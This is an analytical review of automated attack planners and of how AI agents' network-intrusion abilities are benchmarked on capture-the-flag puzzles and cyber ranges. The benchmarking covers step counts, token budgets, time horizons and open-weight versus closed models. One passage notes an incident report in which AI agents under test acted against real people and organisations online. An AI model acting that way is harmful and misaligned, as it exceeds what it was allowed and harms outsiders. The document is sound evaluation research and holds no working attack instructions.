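Real intruders don't have such a list, according to Miller, Alford and colleagues at MITRE. Their paper, *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018), distinguishes between bounded and unbounded uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether an exploit works is bounded, because there are only two possible outcomes and a planner can prepare for both. Uncertainty about what a scan for known flaws will find is also bounded, because the attacker looks only for flaws that the available tools can use.

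An attacker who collects the login details stored on a compromised machine might find none, or might find details for accounts that are unknown, useless for now or immediately useful, often a mix. A planner could prepare for these broad categories, but it could not work out which account gives access to which machine, because it doesn't yet have any record of those accounts.

Miller and colleagues express this by comparing two sets of facts. Let P be all the facts that could be true or false about the network, and let Fᵢ be the subset that the attacker knows about at step i, whether or not the attacker knows if they are true. A contingent planner knows about all the facts in P, though it may not know which are true. An intruder knows about only those in Fᵢ, which grows during the attack. For example, the attacker can consider whether Joe is an administrator only after finding an account called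 Joe.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a small office network. A planner with a full map can see that the path to the target workstation uses two people's accounts and passes through two other machines. At the start, the attacker knows only about the workstation it has already compromised, not about the people, the intermediate machines or the target. They conclude that planning and acting must alternate. The attacker chooses the best next action, carries it out, looks at what it revealed and plans again.

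The CALDERA system finds the actions that are currently possible, builds short plans from them, scores the plans, executes only the first action of the best one, and then starts again with whatever it has learned. A plan's score is R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n, where R(aᵢ) is the value of the action at step i. An action worth 12 adds 12 to the score if it comes first, but only 4 if it comes third.

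CALDERA still needs some way to plan beyond a discovery it hasn't made yet. An earlier MITRE paper, *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2016), described a planner that combined classical planning with probabilistic methods, and tested it in a simulation. According to Miller and colleagues, the early design invented a complete fictional network consistent with what it knew, planned an attack on it, and repeated this many times to find the first action that most often came out best. This beat simpler strategies in simulation but was too slow and too dependent on guesses for the real tool. When CALDERA considers an action that would list the machines on a network, it instead adds one imaginary machine to its knowledge and plans from there, although the real action might reveal dozens.

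The placeholder also shows that "unbounded" needs a narrow reading. Before starting, an attacker could write down a general instruction, such as trying every discovered account on every discovered machine, that covers accounts and machines not yet known. The argument is convincing against a complete list of specific steps, which is what a classical planner produces, but weaker against general rules like this one.

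Miller and colleagues support their view with examples and practical experience, not a controlled comparison. They report that CALDERA fully compromised laboratory networks, but that they had not rigorously tested its planner. The search grows very quickly with the length of the plans and the size of the model, and the system could not reliably target a particular machine. CALDERA also performed poorly in Holm and Helgeson's experiment, which shows that alternating between planning and acting does not guarantee success.

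### The case for the simple model

The main argument for the simple model is that it can handle networks of realistic size. Shmaryahu and colleagues acknowledge that classical planning scales well to large networks, which is why it is used in practice, while their POMDP solver struggled with three machines. The simple model also needs no estimates of how likely each configuration is or how much each machine is worth to an attacker, which researchers have no reliable way to obtain. In his talk, Hoffmann said he had been told that Core Security's customers liked the product so much that the company was reluctant to pay to improve the model.

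Assuming a known network is also reasonable for a defender, who owns the network and may want to know the worst that could happen. Any successful intrusion that uses only the actions in the planner's model is itself a valid plan, so an intruder limited to those actions cannot do better than the optimal plan. Having to search for information can only make the intruder do worse. If the model is accurate and even the optimal plan is hard to carry out, the defender learns that a real intruder would find the goal at least as hard to reach.

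A plan that takes little computation to produce is harder to interpret. Shmaryahu and colleagues call the classical planner's view of the attacker "overly optimistic", because the plan may depend on knowledge that no intruder would have. The defender could then spend time on a path that nobody is likely to find. Hoffmann reports that Core Security's own specialists wanted a tool to identify the attacks a real intruder would attempt, and the simple model cannot do this reliably. Someone also has to give the planner a map of the network. Miller and colleagues wanted their tool to work without one, because they considered configuration details slow to collect and almost impossible for defenders to track completely.

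How much these objections matter depends on what the model is used for. A security team that already has a good map can get useful warnings from the simple model quickly. Speed matters much less for measuring an intruder's ability, because the model gains much of it by skipping discovery, which is part of what the test should measure.

A planner can rely on another component for discovery. In Wang and colleagues' proposed system, a language model updates the planner's facts and the effects of its actions during the attack, while the planner works out which actions are possible and selects the next one. The planner therefore doesn't need a complete map at the start. But its choices depend on what the language model finds and how well it interprets it, so a different language model could lead the same planner to choose a different attack path.

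## How are AI models' intrusion abilities measured now?

In most tests of AI models' intrusion skills, evaluators give an agent security tools and a target, let it work without help, and record how far it gets. These tests involve no planner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, uses both short puzzles that test one skill each and cyber ranges in which an agent must chain many steps. Over its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

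### Puzzles and cyber ranges

The puzzles are mostly capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), a format taken from security competitions. The builders hide a piece of text, the flag, in a flawed system, and an agent must produce that text to prove it got in, so marking is automatic. A challenge might involve weak encryption or reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

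AISI grades its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. The set of 70 that it uses for comparisons over time has 18 puzzles for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 for experts with more than ten (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

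AI models have quickly become better at solving hard puzzles, and a test can't rank models that all get perfect scores on it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. SecurityWeek reported that in OpenAI's own testing, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits.

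High puzzle scores also don't show whether a model can combine its skills. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that the leading models of the time scored about 70% on questions about security knowledge, but 20–40% in contests where they had to attack other systems while defending their own. Those scores are now out of date, but the gap is a good reason to test both knowledge and practical skill. The security company Irregular similarly says in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own errors. The benchmark's scenarios use attack trees, which record each step's preconditions and dependencies, much as a planner's action set does.

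AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts with a foothold and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, which includes stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. (Such systems run physical equipment.)

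In The Last Ones, the agent has to explore the network, which a classical planner does not do. The builders know the attack path they intended, so they can count the agent's steps along it.

### Completions and steps

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs.

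Counting only complete runs does not distinguish a run that fails at the last step from one that fails at the first, so AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. In the April tests, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three complete runs.

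Steps are also uneven units. If they have to come in order, a run's score is the number of steps the agent completed before the first one it couldn't do. An agent that could do every step except the fifth would score 4, while one that could do only the first 16 would score 16, although the first agent has far more of the necessary skills. Something like this happened on Cooling Tower in April, when Mythos Preview got stuck in a part of the range that was ordinary office computing. Its failure was therefore poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

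Step counts show where an agent stalls. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. But AISI notes that it can't tell from the record whether a model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long operation going. Giving the agent a finished plan from a planner might help distinguish the two.

### Tokens and money

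Evaluators limit the number of tokens (words or parts of words) an agent can use in a run, and this budget can change the score a great deal. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and Irregular ran with much larger budgets than usual. Older models tended to get stuck early, so extra tokens helped them little. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

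AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If S(T) is the success rate with a budget of T tokens, then

S(T) ≈ S(T₀) + k × log₂(T/T₀),

where T₀ is a smaller budget and k is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points from about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. The pattern must end somewhere, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but it explains why a low score on a small budget is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

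AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. This probably isn't enough to find the limit of a model's ability, because Mythos Preview was still making progress when its tokens ran out. When an agent's record becomes too long for the model to read at once, the test software condenses it, so the score depends partly on how well the software does this.

The same token budget can cost very different amounts with different models. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. The extra runs would help if the model's failures were partly due to chance, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

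Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. Raising the budget lowers the cost per success at first, but beyond some point it rises again because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but a larger budget may reveal abilities that this one misses.

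### How much ten runs can show

Ten runs can show that a model is able to complete a range, since one success is enough, but they give only a poor estimate of how often it would succeed. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty by giving the underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

For 6 completions in 10 runs, the lower end of the exact interval is the success rate p at which six or more completions would happen only 2.5% of the time:

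Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed from k = 6 to k = 10.

This gives p ≈ 26%. The upper end is the rate at which six or fewer completions would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is about 88%. The same calculation for each of AISI's results gives:

| Model and range | Completed runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
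| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

The intervals for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap widely, though overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. Between them, the models completed 9 of 20 runs. If those nine completions were split at random between two sets of ten runs, one set would have at least three more than the other about 37% of the time. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this range than GPT-5.5, and equally weak evidence that it was better than the first version. However, the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the first had failed to do.

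More runs would make it easier to tell models apart. If one model's true success rate were 60% and another's were 30%, an evaluator would need about 42 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At $85 a run, that would cost about $3,600 per model. But more runs would still only measure success on this one network, and a model might do much better or worse on another.

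### Human time as the unit of difficulty

A 73% success rate on a set of puzzles and an average of 22 steps on a cyber range have no common unit. The most widely used yardstick today is the time a human expert would need for the same task. METR, a research non-profit, developed this method for software tasks, and several groups have applied it to security.

Evaluators first assign a human time to each task and record how often a model succeeds. They then fit a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. A typical curve is

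P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and b determines how steeply success falls. The model succeeds half the time when t = h, so h is called its 50% time horizon. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, at h/4^(1/b). If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The two figures describe the same model, so a time horizon means little without its success threshold. It also refers to how long the human would take, and the model may be much faster or slower.

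For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. AISI also tracks how fast the horizons of the best models grow. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. Its latest published estimate, from February 2026, was that they had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

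The estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when each model was left out in turn. The human times are a bigger concern, because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The horizons of the strongest models depend largely on only six tasks, those estimated to take eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them.

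If every human time were wrong by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious because they change the doubling time too. Suppose the best models went from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 14 months. That is three doublings, at about 4.7 months each. If the "eight-hour" tasks really took experts four hours, there were only two doublings, at seven months each.

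Human times taken from competition records can make models' time horizons misleadingly short. Peters, an independent researcher, first estimated security time horizons in June 2025, and later described the results in Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, which had been doubling roughly every five months. AISI put the figure for mid-2025 at over an hour. The tasks and test conditions differed, but a tenfold gap is still striking when both measurements are supposed to use the same unit. This may be partly because Peters used "first blood" times, which record how long the fastest team in a competition took to solve a puzzle. In a discussion of Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a reader objected that an ordinary expert would take longer. Peters agreed, and thought this could be a significant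 reason for the low horizons.

A later study by Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with two million tokens, could solve half of the tasks that take experts about three hours. Estimates of the growth rate differ less between studies than estimates of the horizons themselves, as one would expect if each study had its own fairly constant error in human times.

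The strongest models have also reached the end of AISI's scale. The longest of its short tasks takes an estimated 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. AISI keeps its token limit at 2.5 million so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A recent model's measured horizon therefore depends partly on a restriction that a real attacker wouldn't face.

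Ranges offer longer tasks, but AISI had only two when it made these estimates, too few to fit a curve. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is itself an estimate. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, which struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard. Using a planner's lowest-cost path would avoid the variation between human experts, though the costs would also need some justification.

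### Open-weight models catch up with a moving target

AISI has since built harder ranges and used them to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, with closed models, whose developers control access. The delay before open-weight models match closed ones matters to defenders because people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and its developer can't recall it.

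In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short puzzles. On the ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gave the ranges less weight because it had few of them. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well behind the strongest models on The Last Ones when NIST reported its results.

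Its successor did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares Moonshot AI's newer model with a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed scores. Both models had up to 200 million tokens per run and worked in networks cut off from the internet. (In July, agents in another AISI test had acted against real people and organisations online, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.)

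The first new range, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and a 23-step attack path. The agent starts inside the network. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside without login details and has to get in through a vulnerable website.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 runs completed, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 runs completed, average step 19 of 23 |
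| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 runs completed | No runs completed, best run reached step 21 of 23 |

Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, though two OpenAI models had already done so, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

These results support calling the models "comparable" only in a loose sense. The exact 95% confidence interval is 3 to 56% for 2 completions in 10 and 7 to 65% for 3 in 10, so either model could be considerably more reliable than the other. The similar step averages on Doing Life are somewhat better evidence, because they also include the incomplete runs. AISI cautions that it can't rule out modest differences.

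Each successful Kimi run cost about $42, according to Faisal. Irregular recommends measuring cost per success, which is higher because it includes the cost of failed runs. If a failed run also costs $42, the cost per success is $140 for a model that completes 3 of 10 runs and $420 for one that completes 1 of 10.

AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled, but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in the form available to the public. Kimi refused none of the tasks. The comparison therefore fairly reflects what the models can do, but it understates how much easier Kimi would be for an attacker to use.

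AISI concludes that the delay has broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or slightly more if one counts to November, when Moonshot AI released the weights. The July estimate for ranges alone was almost seven months, so the delay on long attacks may have shortened, but it's hard to be sure because AISI used The Last Ones in July and new ranges in December. The delay also only compares models with each other, so it can stay the same while both the leading and the trailing models become able to break into networks that neither could have entered half a year earlier.

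## Could a planner serve as the fixed reference for AI models?

Comparing two current models, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, shows which one is ahead but not how much both have improved. A fixed reference could show that if it met four requirements. It has to stay the same while the models change. It has to give the same result when an evaluator repeats a measurement. It has to give better scores to agents that are better at intrusion. And it has to keep measuring improvement in the strongest models, which a set of puzzles can't do once those models solve them all.

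A classical planner is a steady reference. Varunsegar (2026) notes in *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* that rerunning a deterministic planner on the same files adds no information, because the plan is always the same. An agent's results would still vary from run to run. The planner's role determines whether it also ranks agents correctly and leaves room to measure stronger ones. It could provide an answer key for scoring an agent's progress, attack the same target for comparison, or rank targets by difficulty.

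### The planner as an answer key

Evaluators often count an agent's steps along the path the range's builders intended, which makes it hard to score an agent that takes another sensible route. A planner can calculate the shortest remaining path from any position, so it could score any route made up of listed actions. This requires complete knowledge of the network, which is unrealistic for an intruder but appropriate for an evaluator.

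Let d(s) be the lowest cost of reaching the goal from state s, and let s₀ be the starting state. An agent's progress in state s is 1 − d(s)/d(s₀). In the four-machine example, the lowest-cost route from Start costs 20. An agent that has taken A has a remaining cost of 10, so its progress is 1 − 10/20 = 50%. An agent that has taken B could continue from there at a cost of 30, or return to Start and go through A at a cost of 20. Its lowest remaining cost is still 20, so its progress is 0%.

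*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) used something close to this. The researchers built MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. For ten of them, they wrote reference solutions based on an attack graph, in which each task led to a new state, such as access to a particular server. They compared these solutions with the logs of an agent that had a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. The agent completed 1% to 30% of the tasks, depending on the language model. The comparison showed partial progress even on networks where the agent never captured anything of value.

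Without a calculated key, people have to judge progress themselves. Wang and colleagues, whose CheckMate system joins a planner to a language model, defined eleven milestones and compared every test with the known solution by hand. A calculated key would save this work and remove differences between judges' assessments.

The main weakness of an answer key is that it includes only the routes its action set allows. Suppose B has a flaw that nobody listed, which gives access to Goal at a cost of 2. An agent that takes B in order to use this flaw is doing well, but the key gives it 0% until it reaches Goal. If it runs out of tokens first, the evaluator may never notice the flaw. If the evaluator does notice and adds the missing action, the lowest cost from Start falls to 5 + 2 = 7, and other agents' scores change too:

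| Machine the agent has taken | Progress with the old key | Progress with the new key |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 10/20 = 50% | 1 − 7/7 = 0% |
| B | 1 − 20/20 = 0% | 1 − 2/7 = 71% |

Adding one action has reversed the ranking of the two agents. The evaluator can recalculate old scores if the logs still exist, but anyone who relied on the published scores has the wrong ranking. Whether an agent reached the goal doesn't depend on the key, so comparing full completions over time is safer than comparing partial progress.

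Unlisted routes are a practical problem even when the builders know their network well. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates attack paths for defence exercises and was used on a 46-machine network belonging to the Singapore Armed Forces' exercise programme. The system found open ports, default passwords and permissive firewall rules that the builders hadn't intended, but it missed routes that people used. One human-written scenario for the same exercise misused features of Windows networks and used no exploits for catalogued software flaws. AEGIS mainly looks for published exploits, so an answer key made from its output would probably have left out most of that scenario.

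A planner can also produce attack paths that don't work. Varunsegar translated 16 attack techniques into PDDL and tested them on an isolated Windows machine. In one test, an account had administrator rights but could not use them over the network until Varunsegar changed a Windows setting. A planner given only the fact "the attacker has administrator rights" would produce a logically valid plan that fails on any machine with the default setting. Varunsegar added a separate fact for the setting.

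The study's main question was whether sorting facts into nine categories worked better than sorting them into five. The planner solved 13 of the 16 techniques with either scheme, but the results had to match because the nine-category version contained the same facts under different labels. The finer categories captured a real distinction for only one technique. The administrator example is more informative because the result there depended on whether the model contained the right fact, not on how many categories it had.

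Even a planning model built from test results can contain a step that nobody has got to work. Varunsegar's main example is a valid four-step plan, but its third step, which collects stored login details, failed in all 11 tests. The step stayed in the plan because the model included a placeholder condition for it. An agent would lose marks for failing a step that the researcher couldn't complete either.

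Writing thousands of actions by hand is slow, so researchers have started to use language models. In *From Sands to Mansions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to turn the documentation of five attack tools into 5,555 actions for a system called Aurora. The model had to choose each action's preconditions and effects from a fixed vocabulary, and Aurora excluded the action if no term fitted. This reduces invented facts but leaves gaps in the action set.

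*CVE2AP* tests a similar approach on the descriptions of 21 known flaws. A planner could solve 78.6% of the planning models generated by the best language model. Another language model rated 93.1% of them faithful to the flaw, but only 53.8% passed a check based on text similarity. Nobody executed the attacks, so it is unclear which of these two measures of faithfulness is more accurate.

In Varunsegar's study, 89 of the 808 facts that a language model proposed (about 11%) needed correction. If such errors were independent and went uncorrected, a plan that relied on ten facts would have all ten right only about 31% of the time (0.89¹⁰). A key written by a language model may also have the same gaps as the models it is used to grade. If the evaluator rewrites the key with a newer model each year, the key is no longer fixed.

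### The planner as a rival

An evaluator can compare a planner and an AI model on the same target without first working out how hard the target is, because an easy target helps both. The clearest precedent, from outside security, is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which tested three classical planners and several generations of language models on the same 360 planning problems, from stacking blocks to transporting goods. A separate program checked every plan the language models wrote. The paper also repeated the test with all names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a planner but prevents a language model from using the meaning of the words.

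| System | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

The planners' scores stayed the same while OpenAI's models went from 0 to 205, as a yardstick requires. But Gemini 3.1 Pro then overtook all three planners on the ordinary problems, so "better than the planner" no longer distinguishes it from stronger models. Corrêa and colleagues can generate harder problems, and their block puzzles already had up to 477 blocks, but then the problems rather than the planners would make it possible to measure further improvement. A stricter test could also help, because this one accepted any valid plan, and the researchers say that classical planners still have a decisive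 advantage at finding the shortest one.

The ranking also depended on the mix of problems. GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number overall, but GPT-5 led 38 to 18 in one category of 45 problems and trailed 14 to 34 in another of the same size. With more problems of the second kind, LAMA would have come out ahead. The choice of planner matters too, since GPT-5 was about level with LAMA but solved 29 fewer problems than Scorpion Maidu.

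Findings from this kind of comparison can go out of date quickly. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward on five kinds of problem, and concluded that the models needed support from a classical planner to perform consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without tools, has since beaten the planners.

Corrêa and colleagues gave the planners and the language models the same complete description of each problem. In an intrusion, the planner would start with knowledge that the model has to gather. Tung and colleagues' results suggest that this knowledge matters a lot. They tested two agents, Cochise and OpenHands, on the exercise network without giving them a map. Both used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each made three attempts lasting between 2 and 5.5 hours. Cochise never got into the network, while OpenHands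 got in every time but never moved on to another machine.

AEGIS had full access to every machine. It first tested exploits one at a time and kept those that worked, then searched for an attack path by running them in different orders. It found and carried out a path through several machines to the server that controls the Windows network. AEGIS uses language models and a search method that learns from each attempt, so it isn't a classical planner, but like one, it had information about the network in advance.

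The comparison doesn't isolate the value of that knowledge, because AEGIS also used a different language model and had routines designed to prevent mistakes the researchers had seen the other two agents make. People played the victims when an attack required someone to open a file, and technical problems cut short the other agents' runs. Newer models are much better at working without a map. Mythos Preview, for example, has completed The Last Ones from a foothold. Tung and colleagues expect the advantage of inside knowledge to shrink as models improve.

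An evaluator could make the comparison fairer by giving the model the same map, but the test would then leave out discovery. The evaluator could instead compare the model with a tool that explores the network itself without using a language model. Skandylas and Asplund (2024) present such a tool, ADAPT, in *Automated Penetration Testing*. It chooses each scan or attack by calculating how useful it is likely to be. They tested it on a network from a university ethical hacking course whose practical work takes students the equivalent of three weeks full-time. Given only the range of network addresses and the names of the flags, ADAPT captured all 11 flags without human help.

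That result is weak evidence of how ADAPT would perform elsewhere, because Skandylas and Asplund chose its 57 attack techniques to include everything the network required. They wanted to test its decisions, not the size of its library. Singer and colleagues got the opposite result with Caldera, which had over 1,000 actions but failed to capture any key data or machine on the ten MHBench networks. A system without a language model can therefore score anywhere from zero to a perfect score, depending on how well its actions suit the target. Neither extreme is useful for comparing AI models, because any agent that captures anything beats a zero and no agent can beat a perfect score.

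### The planner as a difficulty scale

Evaluators could also use a planner to rank the targets by difficulty instead of comparing it with the agents. Plan length or cost would give puzzles and cyber ranges a common unit, without anyone having to time human experts. The scale would have no upper limit, because an evaluator could always build a network that requires a longer plan.

Some evidence suggests that the number of steps matters. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five systems based on language models and analysed 200 failed attempts. On web puzzles that typically take one to three steps, better tools would have fixed 68% of the failures. On a five-machine Windows network, where attacks take five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted even with better tools. For example, the agents forgot login details they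 had found or committed to one route too early. With GPT-5, the five systems solved 40–49% of the puzzles but took over only one or two of the five machines.

Longer attacks were therefore harder, and agents failed at them for different reasons. But the Windows network differed from the web puzzles in many ways besides length, so the study doesn't show how much the number of steps contributed to these results.

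Deng and colleagues also had a language model estimate how many steps remained at different points in an attack. The estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but their order was roughly right, with a rank correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ordering). Step counts may therefore be more useful for ranking targets than for saying that one is twice as hard as another, although a planner's counts might behave differently from a model's estimates.

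A planner's step count also depends on how its author chose to model attacks. In Varunsegar's study, nine techniques each had a one-action plan. They included listing the programs running on a machine and scheduling a task, although only 2 of 12 tests of task scheduling succeeded cleanly. Aurora's attack chains, by contrast, average about 55 steps. Aurora plans each attack in 12 stages and can produce longer chains if the user allows more actions per stage. On a scale based on plan length, allowing more actions would make the same network look harder to attack.

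A more basic problem is that the best plan leaves out wrong turns, which are much of what makes an intrusion hard for an agent. CheckMate broke into one practice target in three steps, but that plan length would not have predicted the 26 steps taken by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code abandoned scans that needed only a small correction, switched repeatedly between approaches and spent time on exploits that weren't the best available.

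Two networks can each require three steps but differ in how many attempts an agent needs. In the first, the agent has only one possible action at each step. In the second, it has ten that look equally good, and only one works. If the agent tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 attempts on average at each step, or 16.5 in total, compared with three in the first network. A classical planner returns a three-step plan for both. A contingent planner, which prepares for a list of possibilities, could distinguish them, but only if someone had listed the false leads.

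Tung and colleagues' study gives another reason for doubt, though it measured difficulty for defenders. The scenarios generated by AEGIS compromised three or four machines, while the human-written ones compromised 11 and 28. The 75 participants whose ratings the researchers analysed found the two kinds almost equally challenging to investigate, with a difference of 0.015 points on a seven-point scale. An attacker might still have found the larger scenarios harder to carry out.

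An experiment could test whether plan cost predicts which networks are hard for agents. An evaluator would calculate the lowest plan cost for each of many networks, run the same agent several times on each one, and measure how well the cost predicts the agent's success rate. None of the studies discussed here did this.

### What researchers have compared so far

Researchers who have combined or compared planners and language models have mostly tried to build better attack tools, not to measure AI models. The table includes three systems without a classical planner (Incalmo, ADAPT and AEGIS) because they are the nearest alternatives.

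| Study | Targets | Compared with | Outcome | Attacks executed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skandylas and Asplund (ADAPT) | Two practice machines and a teaching network | No other system | All 11 flags on the teaching network | Yes |
| Singer and colleagues (Incalmo) | 40 networks | Other language-model agents | Captured a key asset in 37 networks, against 3 for the best other agent | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (CheckMate) | 120 vulnerable applications | Three coding agents and four earlier systems | 88% of attempts gained a user's access to the target, more than any other system | Yes |
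| Tung and colleagues (AEGIS) | One network of 46 machines | Two agents without a map, and two human-written scenarios | Reached the central Windows server, while the agents never got past their first machine | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (Aurora) | One network of 15 machines | Scripted tools and expert-made attacks | All 250 attack chains spread to a second machine | Yes |
| Varunsegar | 16 techniques on one machine | Nine categories of fact against five | 13 techniques solved with either | Single techniques only |
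| *CVE2AP* | Descriptions of 21 flaws | Six language models | Up to 78.6% of the planning models solvable | No |

CheckMate provides the most direct evidence of what a planner adds to an AI agent. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, it cost 53% less than Claude Code and took 54% less time, using the same language model. It was also more consistent. When the researchers ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded on all three attempts for every task, while Claude Code did so for 75% of tasks. That gap is smaller than it looks, because a success rate of 91% per attempt would be enough to produce the 75% figure if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

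Part of the improvement might have come from CheckMate's library of prepared actions rather than from planning. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Code a searchable collection of information about specialised tools and, separately, had it keep a structured plan. Both changes made Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was still cheaper and faster, which supports the view that planning itself helped. However, each target was a single vulnerable application, so the test didn't include long paths through a network, where a planner would probably help most.

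CheckMate would not work as a fixed reference, because a newer language model could change its attack path. When the goal isn't yet within reach, the language model chooses the next action from the planner's list. Aurora is closer to a pure planner during the attack, since a language model writes the actions beforehand and a classical planner arranges them. If a step fails, Aurora removes it and replans that stage. But Aurora assumes a known network, and its developers compared it with scripted tools and expert-made attacks, not with AI agents.

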